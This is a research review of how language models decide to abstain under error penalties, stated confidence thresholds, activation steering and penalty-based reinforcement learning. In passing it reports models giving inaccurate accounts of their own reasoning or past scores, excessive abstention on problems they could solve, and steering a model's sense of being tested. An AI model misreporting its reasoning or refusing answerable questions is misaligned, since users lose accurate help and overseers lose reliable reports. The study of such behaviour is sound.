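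The five principles also leave the points unchanged, yet they made GPT-5 mini more cautious. Each had some effect alone. For example, the instruction to treat all topics with respect and humility reduced the share of given answers that were wrong from 41.8% to 37.9%. That instruction gives almost no guidance on when to answer, so it probably worked by making the model more careful in general. All five principles together reduced the share to 35.5%. A set of equally long but irrelevant principles would have been a useful control.

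### Why some penalty sweeps came out flat

These results conflict less with the flat sweeps than they first appear to. Once the prompt offered a reward for abstaining, GPT-5 mini's abstention rate rose by 4 percentage points across the range of rewards. Among 128 questions, that would amount to about five extra abstentions, too few to distinguish from chance. The 100-point penalty had no visible effect on GPT-5 mini in either experiment. It is still unclear why announcing a reward caused such a large jump, and why the four models in the *Nature* experiment responded to the size of the penalty at all.

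One difference is that the open rubric stated how confident a model had to be before answering. Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty and left the models to derive the threshold, a step that models often skip when they are also working on a hard question. A stated threshold isn't necessary for every change in caution, because Zong and colleagues announced none and still doubled GPT-5 mini's abstention rate. It isn't always sufficient either, since Moon's small open models made little use of a required confidence even when the prompt also gave the probability that their answer was right. But among the experiments with larger models, the graded response appeared where the prompt stated the threshold, so the stated threshold is the most promising explanation.

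Instruction-following is also the explanation that implies the least about a model's goals. A model can follow the instruction "Answer only if you are 90% sure" without caring about points or understanding why a penalty of 9 calls for that level of confidence.

The wording of the payoffs may also explain the different results, because Wang and colleagues only threatened a loss, while Zong and colleagues also offered a reward for abstaining. The wording clearly matters for GPT-5 mini. Adding a one-point penalty to a prompt without a reward raised its abstention rate from 12% to 15%, and adding a reward of 0.2 then raised it to 31%. The reward had the larger effect even though it raised the break-even confidence by only 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, while the penalty had raised it by 0.5. Perhaps a reward makes "I don't know" look like an acceptable answer instead of a failure to answer. But rewarding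 abstention doesn't guarantee a graded response, since Moon did so and found none. The frontier models also responded to penalties without a reward.

Differences between the models can't be the whole explanation, because both experiments tested GPT-5 mini, though the appendix to *I-CALM* gives its identifier as "openai/gpt-5.5", which would be a different model. This is probably a mistake, since the model got only 13% of the questions right on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and OpenAI reported 22% for GPT-5 mini on the original.

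How often a model abstains may depend as much on the settings as on the model. GPT-5 mini left 52% of SimpleQA questions unanswered in OpenAI's figures, but it answered every SimpleQA-Verified question when Zong and colleagues ran it at minimum reasoning effort with a prompt that asked for an answer and didn't mention abstention. The model's high default caution is therefore not fixed. Reasoning effort, the required answer format and the change of questions could each have contributed to the difference.

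Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite responded only weakly to payoffs and more strongly to the principles. The *Nature* experiment used four flagship models, while Moon tested small models and the sweep by Mohamadi and colleagues included several older ones. Greater ability could therefore explain the graded response just as well as the stated threshold does.

The choice of questions also had a large effect. With the same full prompt and payoffs, GPT-5 mini abstained on 44% of PopQA questions but only 26% of SimpleQA-Verified questions. It was right on just 13% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions it answered, so it abstained less on the dataset where it should have abstained much more. Its abstention informedness fell from 0.44 to 0.11, meaning its abstentions hardly distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

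This resembles the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where most models were very confident and usually wrong. A model that cannot recognise its errors will abstain on few additional questions as the penalty rises, even if it is trying to maximise its score. PopQA may make ignorance easier to notice because many of its questions ask for one simple fact about an obscure subject. But difficulty alone does not prevent models from adjusting to the penalty, since the four frontier models abstained more as it rose on the original SimpleQA.

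No experiment has varied the penalty and the required confidence separately. A direct test would give the same four frontier models the same SimpleQA questions under the open rubric, once with only the penalty and once with only the required confidence. If the graded response appeared with only the penalty, the models would have to be deriving it from the points, but if it appeared only in the run that stated the required confidence, they would be following an instruction.

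## Whether a model's own confidence drives the choice to abstain

A model can follow the instruction "answer only if you are 90% sure" only if it has an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and that estimate affects whether it answers. The flat penalty sweeps don't show whether either condition holds. The models in Wang and colleagues' test stated much the same confidence at every penalty, but the confidence a model states when asked may have little to do with what makes it abstain.

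Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence *c* is at least some threshold *T*. Its caution is confidence-driven if lowering *c* makes it abstain more, and incentive-driven if changing the payoffs moves *T*. Goal-directed caution has to be incentive-driven, so a model that abstains when its confidence is low may still have no goal, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke even when nobody is home to hear it.

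*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports a four-phase study of confidence in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. The prompts asked for a single digit, which left little room for reasoning. The researchers excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results describe models that abstain fairly readily.

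### Confidence before there is a way out

In the first phase, the models could not abstain. They answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions that the researchers had converted to multiple choice, with four options each. Another model had written the wrong options, and some were absurd. For example, the options for a question about who won an engineering award in 2010 included "Golden Gate". GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

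Before a model prints a digit, it assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. Kumaran and colleagues used the probability of the chosen digit as the model's confidence, after correcting it for overconfidence. The correction, called temperature scaling, divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant. The researchers chose the constant that made confidence match accuracy most closely on a separate set of 1,000 questions. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o, which reduces odds of 60 to 1 between two options to about 2.7 to 1, and 29.3 for DeepSeek, which makes the same odds nearly even.

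The correction doesn't change how a model's answers rank by confidence, so it can't help tell right answers from wrong ones. On the test questions, a randomly chosen right answer from GPT-4o has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemma the figure is 63%.

In a separate step, each model rated its confidence in words. These ratings were worse at picking out right answers, scoring 53–60% on the same measure.

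### Free abstention

The second phase repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| Qwen | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |

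The implicit threshold is the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The prompt did not state one, so the researchers inferred it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the choices:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty

The threshold is the confidence level at which the chance of abstaining is 50%, which is where *z* is zero. GPT-4o's threshold of 77% depends on which other variables the analysis includes. The published coefficients for a curve based on confidence alone give a threshold of about 56%, so the exact value is not very reliable.

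A model might also abstain because of features of the question rather than its own confidence. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. They compared the question with Wikipedia articles to estimate how easily a reader could find relevant information, and used a numerical summary of its wording to capture topic and style. When they analyzed GPT-4o's abstentions using confidence and all these measures together, a typical difference in confidence had about ten times as much effect as a typical difference in any other measure.

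Confidence was by far the best of these predictors, but it predicted abstention only loosely. A curve based on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, on a scale where 0 means the curve predicts no better than the overall abstention rate and 1 means a perfect fit. Adding all the other measures raised the pseudo-R² to 0.139.

GPT-4o's accuracy also improved little when it abstained on more than half the questions. It was right on 69.1% of those it answered, compared with 63.7% when it answered everything. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones, which gives an abstention informedness of only about 0.1.

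The confidence ratings that the models gave in words still helped predict abstention after controlling for the probability-based measure. Since these ratings were barely better than chance at identifying right answers, the models seem to have acted on poor estimates. Their problem was at least partly that they judged their own answers poorly, not that they failed to use those judgements when deciding whether to abstain.

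The researchers recorded Gemma's internal activity in the first phase, just before the model answered, and used it to predict which questions Gemma would decline in the second. After they allowed for both kinds of confidence and all the other measures, predictions from this activity still ranked a declined question above an answered one about 75% of the time. Something besides measured confidence may therefore also drive abstention, though the researchers don't know what this additional information is.

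The prompt makes the second phase harder to interpret. It included an instruction to be very careful, a warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." In fact, every question had a correct option. The abstention rates are therefore weak evidence of how cautious the models are without such urging. A model may also have picked the fifth option because it judged the other four to be wrong, which would require no judgement about its own reliability.

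### Changing the activity inside the model

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, for example if an obscure topic lowers one and raises the other. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested for a cause by changing Gemma's internal activity directly, a method called activation steering. (They could not do this with GPT-4o, because it requires access to the inside of the model.)

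As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can compute a steering vector by averaging the activations over questions on which the model was confident, then subtracting the average over questions on which it was unsure. Adding a small multiple of this vector to the activations should make the model more confident on a new question, and subtracting it should make the model less confident, without changing the prompt. Researchers have used the same method to change whether a model expects a test.

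Kumaran and colleagues built their vector from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector would not simply capture the difference between right and wrong answers. They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. It abstained on about 28% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

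Steering along this direction clearly affects abstention, but the direction may not represent confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of the abstain option. The best answer averaged 0.64 and the abstain option 0.12 in the high-confidence group, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The groups differed both in how confident Gemma was in an answer and in how close it was to abstaining. The vector might mostly encode a tendency to choose the abstain option, which would explain why steering changed how often Gemma chose it. A vector from the first phase, which had no abstain option, would have avoided this problem. The researchers used the second phase because steering vectors are usually taken from the situation in which they will be applied.

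They used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes by which it might occur, to try to find out how the steering worked. Suppose a training course raises people's pay, either by improving their skills or by giving them a certificate that employers like. An analyst estimates how much the course improves skills, then how much a given improvement in skills raises pay among people with the same certificate. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the rise in pay that came through skills.

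For Gemma, one possible route was a change in confidence. The other was a change in the decision rule, meaning how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. One unit of steering raised the confidence measure by about 0.11, and a one-unit rise in that measure lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives −0.55. The total effect was −0.82, so the researchers attribute 67.1% of it to confidence. They attribute another 26.2% to the decision rule. (The curve is not a straight line, so the parts do not have to add up exactly.)

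These percentages are less informative than they look. The confidence measure was the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of the abstain option. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than the best answer. The measure therefore tracks the change in the gap that determines whether Gemma abstains, and we would expect most of the effect of steering to pass through it. If steering had left Gemma's confidence in the answers unchanged and only made it more likely to abstain, the gap would have shrunk in the same way.

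### Thresholds from 0 to 100%

In the final phase, the prompt stated a confidence threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. It instructed the model to rate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to give the answer only if the rating was above the threshold. Otherwise the model had to output 5, which now meant asking an "oracle" model for advice.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. GPT-4o's choices depended about equally on the stated threshold (standardised effect 1.03) and on its confidence from the first phase (1.09). Adding confidence to a threshold-only analysis raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. GPT-4o therefore used both, which Moon's small models hardly did.

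The table below shows how closely each model followed the instruction. A model that followed it exactly would give its own confidence and the threshold equal weight. At 80% confidence, for example, it would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold reached 80%.

| Model | Weight of confidence relative to the threshold | Threshold at which a model with 80% confidence abstained half the time |
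|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma | 0.66 | 54% |

All four models were more cautious at this level of confidence than the instruction required. At a threshold of 0%, where the instruction allowed practically any answer, GPT-4o's curve implies that it abstained more than half the time when its confidence was below about 54%. The curve may fit less well at the ends of the range, and the models' private ratings could have been lower than the confidence the researchers calculated. Still, some of GPT-4o's caution seems to have remained when the instruction gave no reason for it.

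Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models may implicitly treat errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions, and they leave open whether training causes this. If so, the extra caution would be a sign of a goal, but a plain habit of abstaining would shift the curve in the same way. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying the penalty for errors, but the researchers did not run one.

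The researchers used confidence from the first phase because the instruction seemed to affect any measure taken later. When they used confidence from the final phase instead, its correlation with abstention was −0.91, while the threshold's was only 0.11. They conclude that the later measure already reflects the decision. The negative correlation is partly arithmetic, since the five probabilities add up to 1 and a higher probability of abstaining leaves less for the answers.

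Gemma needed a different prompt. With the wording used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on an average of 34.4% above that. The threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and tested them at a threshold of 100%, where a model should always abstain because no confidence can exceed it. Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions with 13 of the paraphrases, and the researchers used the one that led it to abstain on every question.

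Choosing a prompt in this way does not explain why Gemma's abstentions also depended on its confidence. Its abstention rate also rose with the threshold when the researchers averaged over all 20 paraphrases. But the original prompt had the same task and the same stated result for abstaining. A model that chose by predicting each option's consequences should not depend so heavily on the phrasing. Gemma's behaviour looks more like a learned rule that only some wordings trigger.

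### Passing the question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models use their confidence when the prompt doesn't tell them how sure they must be to answer. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to get the most correct answers as a team. The prompt includes the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. If the teammate gets 70% right, the model should answer only when it is at least 70% sure.

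The model breaks even on delegating when its confidence equals the teammate's accuracy, which it has to estimate from the record. Delegating differs from abstaining because the question still gets an answer. Even so, the game is closer to an incentive test than an instructed threshold is, because delegating becomes more useful as the teammate gets better.

Almost all the models delegated more when the teammate was more accurate. This counts against a fixed rule that depends only on confidence, though a simple habit of deferring to teammates with good records would also explain it. Some models often answered questions themselves even when the teammate had a perfect record, which made delegating the best choice on every question. OpenAI's models showed this bias towards answering particularly consistently.

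The models made limited use of their own confidence. Ackerman compared each choice with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The strongest relation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Few models showed a relation on all four sets.

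A model can be confident and wrong, so whether its answer was correct is a poor measure of its confidence. For models whose probabilities are available, Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the possible answers. The strongest relation between entropy and the choice to abstain was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures, though the newest in the study date from August 2025.

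Visible signs of difficulty often predicted delegation as well as the model's own confidence did, or better. Of the signs with a significant effect, nearly 30% affected delegation in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at such questions.

This is hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage for confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found. The two analyses may differ because Ackerman also asked the models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. That measures how hard a question looks to the model, whereas Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered correctly. If a model abstains because a question looks hard, and is also less confident on such questions, an analysis without Ackerman's measure could wrongly attribute the abstention to confidence.

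Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Some models gave odd explanations for their choices. Claude Opus 4.1 gave its earlier score as 11 out of 50 in one reply and 32 in another, although the prompt did not indicate which of its answers were right. Grok 3 passed questions to a teammate that had got only 5 out of 50 right, and in one reply described this as a test of whether the teammate might have specific knowledge.

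Ackerman also tested a mechanical explanation that could apply to the fifth option in the four-phase study. When a model chooses between several answers and an option to hold back, weak support for every answer leaves more probability for holding back. The model could then hold back on doubtful questions without assessing its confidence. To test this, Ackerman used a variant of the game in which the model chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it decided to answer. Models that had used their confidence in the main game generally still did, but less strongly.

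In another variant, which was more like the penalty sweeps, models earned a point for a correct answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and could pass. The results were broadly similar, but passing depended more on how hard the question looked. Since the points never changed, this variant could not show whether a larger penalty would have made the models pass more often.

### A second chance to answer

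The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The prompt repeats a question the model has already answered, states that the answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without revealing the original. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman compared the results with a neutral prompt, which claimed that the earlier response had been lost. The score is

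(change rate in the game − change rate with the neutral prompt) / (1 − change rate with the neutral prompt)

A model that changed 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game would score 0.5. The best models scored only about 0.5. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, Ackerman could rule out several simpler explanations, such as picking an option at random, on both sets of multiple-choice questions. The models that did best in this game were not always the best at delegating, so judging whether an answer is likely to be right may be a different skill from predicting what the answer will be.

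A model that is trying to answer correctly should use the information that its first answer was wrong. These models often didn't, but they may have been unable to identify their first answer, so the failure doesn't show that they were indifferent to the result.

### Predicting the result from the input

Kumaran and colleagues describe their findings as evidence of metacognitive control, in which a model monitors its own confidence and acts on it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such claims often go beyond the evidence. For a model to introspect in the strong sense, its response must depend on internal information that an observer couldn't recover from the input alone. The model must also represent something about its own internal states, such as the fact that an answer is a guess. Using those states is not enough, because every computation in a language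 model uses them.

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in which models learned to predict labels based on their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input's initial word representations did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer helped predict them, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

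The same happened with a test of whether models could report the strength of two conflicting beliefs, such as Paris or Rome being the capital of France. A classifier that saw only two names from each example was right 57% of the time on one version, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. In a third test, models had to detect whether a researcher had steered their activations. Two models that seemed able to do this also reported steering when the prompt had only told them to be obsessed with a topic.

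Singh and colleagues did not test the four-phase study, and their criticism applies to only part of it. Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the wording of a question predicted abstention, but they used a summary of the wording that kept only 23% of the variation in its full numerical description. A classifier trained on the whole input, including the answer options, would be a stronger check. The researchers could not read Gemma's confidence from its activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, which is some evidence that the model was not simply reacting to unfamiliar topics.

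The steering result is less vulnerable to this objection, because the input stayed the same while abstention changed. But as Singh and colleagues point out about a similar experiment, if changing a representation changes behaviour, that shows only that the representation has an effect, and the model may not be monitoring it.

Goal-directed caution doesn't require introspection in this strong sense. A model could weigh its chance of being right against the penalty for a wrong answer without representing that chance as a fact about itself, much as a chess program can compare moves without examining its own calculations. The critique therefore weakens the argument that the model has metacognition more than the argument that it has a goal.

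### A fixed rule or a goal

A model that follows a fixed rule of abstaining when its confidence is low could produce the results of the first three phases. Its confidence would predict whether it abstains, and raising or lowering that confidence would change how often it does. Training could have taught the model this rule as a habit.

The final phase adds evidence of flexibility, since GPT-4o changed its behaviour when the threshold changed. But the researchers changed the instruction, not the consequences. The prompt mentioned no points or harm, and abstaining always led to the same advice from the oracle, so GPT-4o may have just been following the instruction.

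The study is more useful for judging whether models lack a skill. GPT-4o can link its abstentions to its confidence and adjust them to a stated threshold, at least on factual multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o barely responded to penalties in Wu and colleagues' single-call test, and this finding makes it less likely that the cause was the lack of a usable sense of its own confidence. It may instead have failed to turn the penalty into a threshold. Its confidence could also be less useful on that test's graduate-level science questions, where more of the uncertainty comes from reasoning.

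Combining steering with payoffs would test more directly whether a model is pursuing a goal. Suppose a correct answer earns a point and nothing else affects the score. Lowering a goal-directed model's confidence should then not make it abstain. A model with a fixed rule would abstain more, as it did without the payoffs. If each error instead lost 9 points, lowering confidence should make both models abstain more. The steering vector would have to come from questions without an abstain option, because a vector that directly promotes abstention could make even a goal-directed model abstain when it had nothing to lose by answering.

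## Models trained with a fixed penalty for errors

When a commercial model replies "I don't know", outsiders can only guess what in its training taught it to. In the first half of *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li tested 11 models under announced penalties. In the second half, they trained small models to abstain, so they know what reward the models received for abstaining during that training.

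Reinforced Hesitation is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that uses three rewards. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. At each training step, the model writes eight replies to each of 256 prompts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies to each prompt more likely. In the main runs, λ stays fixed throughout training, so each value of λ produces a separate model.

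### Knights and knaves

The first models were all trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle quotes five to seven islanders, and the model has to work out which of them are knights and which are knaves. About a third of the puzzles are hard, with one "if" nested inside another.

At λ = 0 the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, Mohamadi and colleagues report errors below 2%, with abstention on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. (The paper is not quite consistent here. In another part of it, the λ = 1 model gets 77.5% right and abstains on 19.5%, which leaves 3%.)

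At λ = 20 the model always abstained, which was too cautious even for that penalty. Always abstaining earns 0, while the λ = 10 model would have averaged 0.559 points per puzzle even with 20 points off for each error. It was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered. The λ = 20 model probably got stuck, because in this kind of training the model learns from differences in score between its eight replies to a prompt. If all eight are "I don't know", they earn the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

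The λ = 10 model nearly did the same. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% near step 80, then fell to about 10% by step 300, while its rate on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. At 97%, about one in five groups of eight would still include an answer if the abstentions were spread evenly. A correct answer in such a group earned more than the abstentions, which could have been enough to get the model answering easy puzzles again.

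The model's caution changed with its consequences, but only because training kept changing the model. Continued training would also change a habit, which is why Adams and Dickinson tested their rats without delivering any food.

### Ability without an obvious goal

The λ = 10 model's accuracy is evidence against the possibility that errors fell because training had damaged the model and left it able to do little except say "I don't know". A damaged model would get many of its remaining answers wrong, and a model that abstained at random would be right about as often as the λ = 0 model, whose accuracy was 84%. The λ = 10 model must still have been able to solve puzzles, and something in it must have distinguished the ones it could solve.

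Mohamadi and colleagues also cite the recovery after step 80 as evidence that the model had kept its ability. I find this less convincing, because the model trained on about 56,000 puzzles over the next 220 steps, perhaps enough to relearn a lost skill.

Selective abstention is much weaker evidence of a goal. The hard puzzles look different from the easy ones, so a habit of abstaining when a puzzle contains nested "ifs" would also produce more abstention on them. The length of the model's own reasoning could also trigger abstention. Replies of more than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) lost even more points than wrong answers, and before training about 90% of replies to hard puzzles reached that limit, compared with 25% for easy ones. The prompt didn't mention points, but it told the model to reply "I don't know" if a problem seemed too complex.

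The models' explanations are consistent with a rule of giving up after a long search. The researchers read 44 abstentions, and the models cited time or effort in 59% of them, as in "This is taking too long", and difficulty in 23%. But a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its reply.

Some of the caution was also excessive. The λ = 10 model abstained on 69–78% of its attempts at three puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved at least 98% of the time, and it was right whenever it answered. It may have underestimated its chances of being right, or it may have been repeating a response that training had rewarded on similar puzzles.

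### Mathematics and medicine

The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They ran each version 16 times on each of 2,538 problems.

| Training penalty λ | Break-even confidence | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
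| 1 | 0.5 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

There were 878 problems on which the λ = 10 model usually abstained. The λ = 0 model got 75.2% of these right, compared with 88.5% overall. By my calculation, they account for about 74% of the λ = 0 model's errors and 29% of its correct answers, which gives an abstention informedness of about 0.45. The λ = 10 model was therefore picking out risky problems, but it also gave up many correct answers.

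A third set of runs, on medical questions, separates the effect of stating a penalty from the effect of training with it. Before any penalty training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 point to 5 slightly lowered the model's abstention rate, from 6.6% to 5.9%, although a higher penalty should have raised it. When separate models were trained with each penalty in the reward, the one trained with the 1-point penalty abstained on about 46% of the questions and the one trained with the 5-point penalty on about 93%.

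### One model for five penalties

A fixed-penalty model is trained with only one value of λ, so training does not reward it for using the value in its prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained another copy of Qwen3.5-4B on MATH with λ drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The prompt stated the current value, and the program used it to score the replies.

This model abstained more at each higher penalty, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest. The abstention rates of the five separately trained models spanned 34 points, so the single model's increase was about 24% of that range.

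A model that ignored the stated penalty would still have had a reasonable policy. The average of the five penalties is 3.6, so its expected reward would be

P(correct) − 3.6 × P(wrong)

which is the same as if λ were fixed at 3.6. The researchers trained a model at exactly that penalty, and it did slightly better than the one that could read λ. They conclude that the training treated the changing penalty partly as noise.

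The fixed-penalty models' scores suggest another reason for the weak response. A model that always behaved like the λ = 2 model would average 0.654 points per problem across the five penalties, while switching to the best of the five models for each penalty would average 0.685. Adapting to each penalty would therefore gain only about 0.03 points per problem, so a model could learn to be fairly cautious at every penalty and lose very little. The weak response therefore doesn't show that a model of this size can't adapt better.

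The 8-point change could have been a flexible response to consequences or a conditional habit. Abstention kept rising from one positive penalty to the next, which rules out the simplest kind of conditional habit. But the model had trained on all five penalty values, with rewards to match, so it could have learned to link each value to a level of caution without working out what the value implied.

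Unfamiliar payoffs would help distinguish these explanations. If a correct answer earns 10 points and an error loses 10, the break-even confidence is 0.5, the same as at λ = 1, but a model that goes by the number after "Wrong" would be as cautious as at λ = 10. Without a test like this, I think a weak conditional habit is the more likely explanation, since the training rewarded such a habit as much as calculation.

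### Why other models ignored the number

Another attempt failed. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with a required confidence drawn at random between 0 and 1. The prompt stated the required confidence and the matching error penalty, but the model's refusal rate hardly depended on either. The model refused too often even at a required confidence of 0, where errors carried no penalty, and it often did worse than a model trained only to be correct.

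He and colleagues trace this failure to one step in the training method, called GRPO. To decide how strongly to encourage or discourage a reply, GRPO compares its reward *R* with the rewards of the other replies to the same prompt:

advantage = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation

If four of eight replies are errors and four are abstentions, the rewards at λ = 1 are −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 for the errors and +1 for the abstentions. At λ = 9 the rewards are −9 and 0, with a mean of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one. The size of the penalty can affect the advantages only when the eight replies include a correct answer, an error and an abstention, and such groups were rare.

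He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training, because the largest penalties made training unstable. The result was the model mentioned earlier, which abstained more as the stated target rose. When they put the division back, the model abstained at nearly the same rate for different targets again. Mohamadi and colleagues had used a variant of GRPO that omits the division, which may be why their model responded at all.

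The improved model's abstention rate also kept rising smoothly for targets up to 0.95, although its training stopped at 0.90. It had therefore learned more than a list of responses to particular numbers, but a smooth rule linking the target to the amount of caution would produce the same result. The prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was at least as high as the target and didn't mention points, so the model had no consequences to work out.

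*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a control in which two models train on the same questions, with the same varying thresholds stated in their prompts. One model's reward follows the stated threshold, while the other's always assumes a threshold of 0.75. If the second model also abstained more at higher stated thresholds, the wording of the prompt would have to be responsible, because that model's reward never depended on the stated threshold.

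### Telling a cautious model that errors are free

Mohamadi and colleagues scored each fixed-penalty model under the other penalties as well as its own. The MATH model trained at λ = 10 earned 0.392 points per problem at its own penalty and 0.640 with no penalty, where the λ = 0 model earned 0.890. This differs from outcome devaluation because the researchers only re-marked the answers. The λ = 10 model wasn't told that errors were no longer penalized, so it had no chance to adjust. The scores measure how many points it loses by being cautious when there is no penalty, but they don't show whether it would stop being cautious if it were told.

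To test whether the model's caution is goal-directed, a researcher would have to tell it that the penalty for errors had been removed. The MATH prompts began with a line listing the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". The researcher would change the −10 in that line to 0, without changing the model's weights or giving feedback on its answers. If the caution is goal-directed, the abstention rate should fall from about 34% to almost zero. The λ = 0 model correctly answered 75% of the problems that the λ = 10 model usually declines, which suggests that the λ = 10 model would gain many points by answering them.

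A few controls would make the result easier to interpret. The λ = 10 model saw the same line throughout training, so any edit to that line might change its behavior. Rewording the line while keeping the 10-point penalty would measure the effect of unfamiliar wording. A separate question could test whether the model understands the scoring. The researchers could also test copies of the model saved at different steps of training. Rats often stop adjusting to changed incentives after extensive training, and a model's caution might become fixed in the same way.

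If the model kept abstaining, the simplest explanation would be habit, though training might also have made it treat avoiding wrong answers as a goal in itself.

He and colleagues have already run something close to this test. For comparison, they used an existing method called TruthRL to train a model with a fixed one-point penalty for errors, then varied the confidence target in its prompt from 0.1 to 0.9. Its abstention rate hardly changed. A target of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.11 points, so the model should have abstained less at that target if its caution depended on the stated requirement. This is some evidence that a fixed penalty produces habitual caution. But the model's training prompts also contained a target that had no effect on reward, so training gave it no incentive to use the number.

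Their own target-reading model did become less cautious when the target was 0, getting 57.4% of all questions right, close to the 58.2% of a model trained only to be correct. However, a tenth of its training prompts had a target of 0, where an abstention scored no better than an error. The model had therefore been trained to answer everything at that target, whereas a devaluation test should measure behaviour before any such training.

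### Training models to state their confidence

Instead of training a model to decide when to abstain, researchers can train it to report how likely its answer is to be right and leave the decision to a simple program. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model the reward

*y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the model's stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. In general, the best report is the true probability *p*, and it earns *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

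If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, the model could gain by giving answers that it knew to be false. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% versus 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21 and the other model's was 0.46. This kind of training therefore provides much of the calibration that many models in the penalty sweeps lacked.

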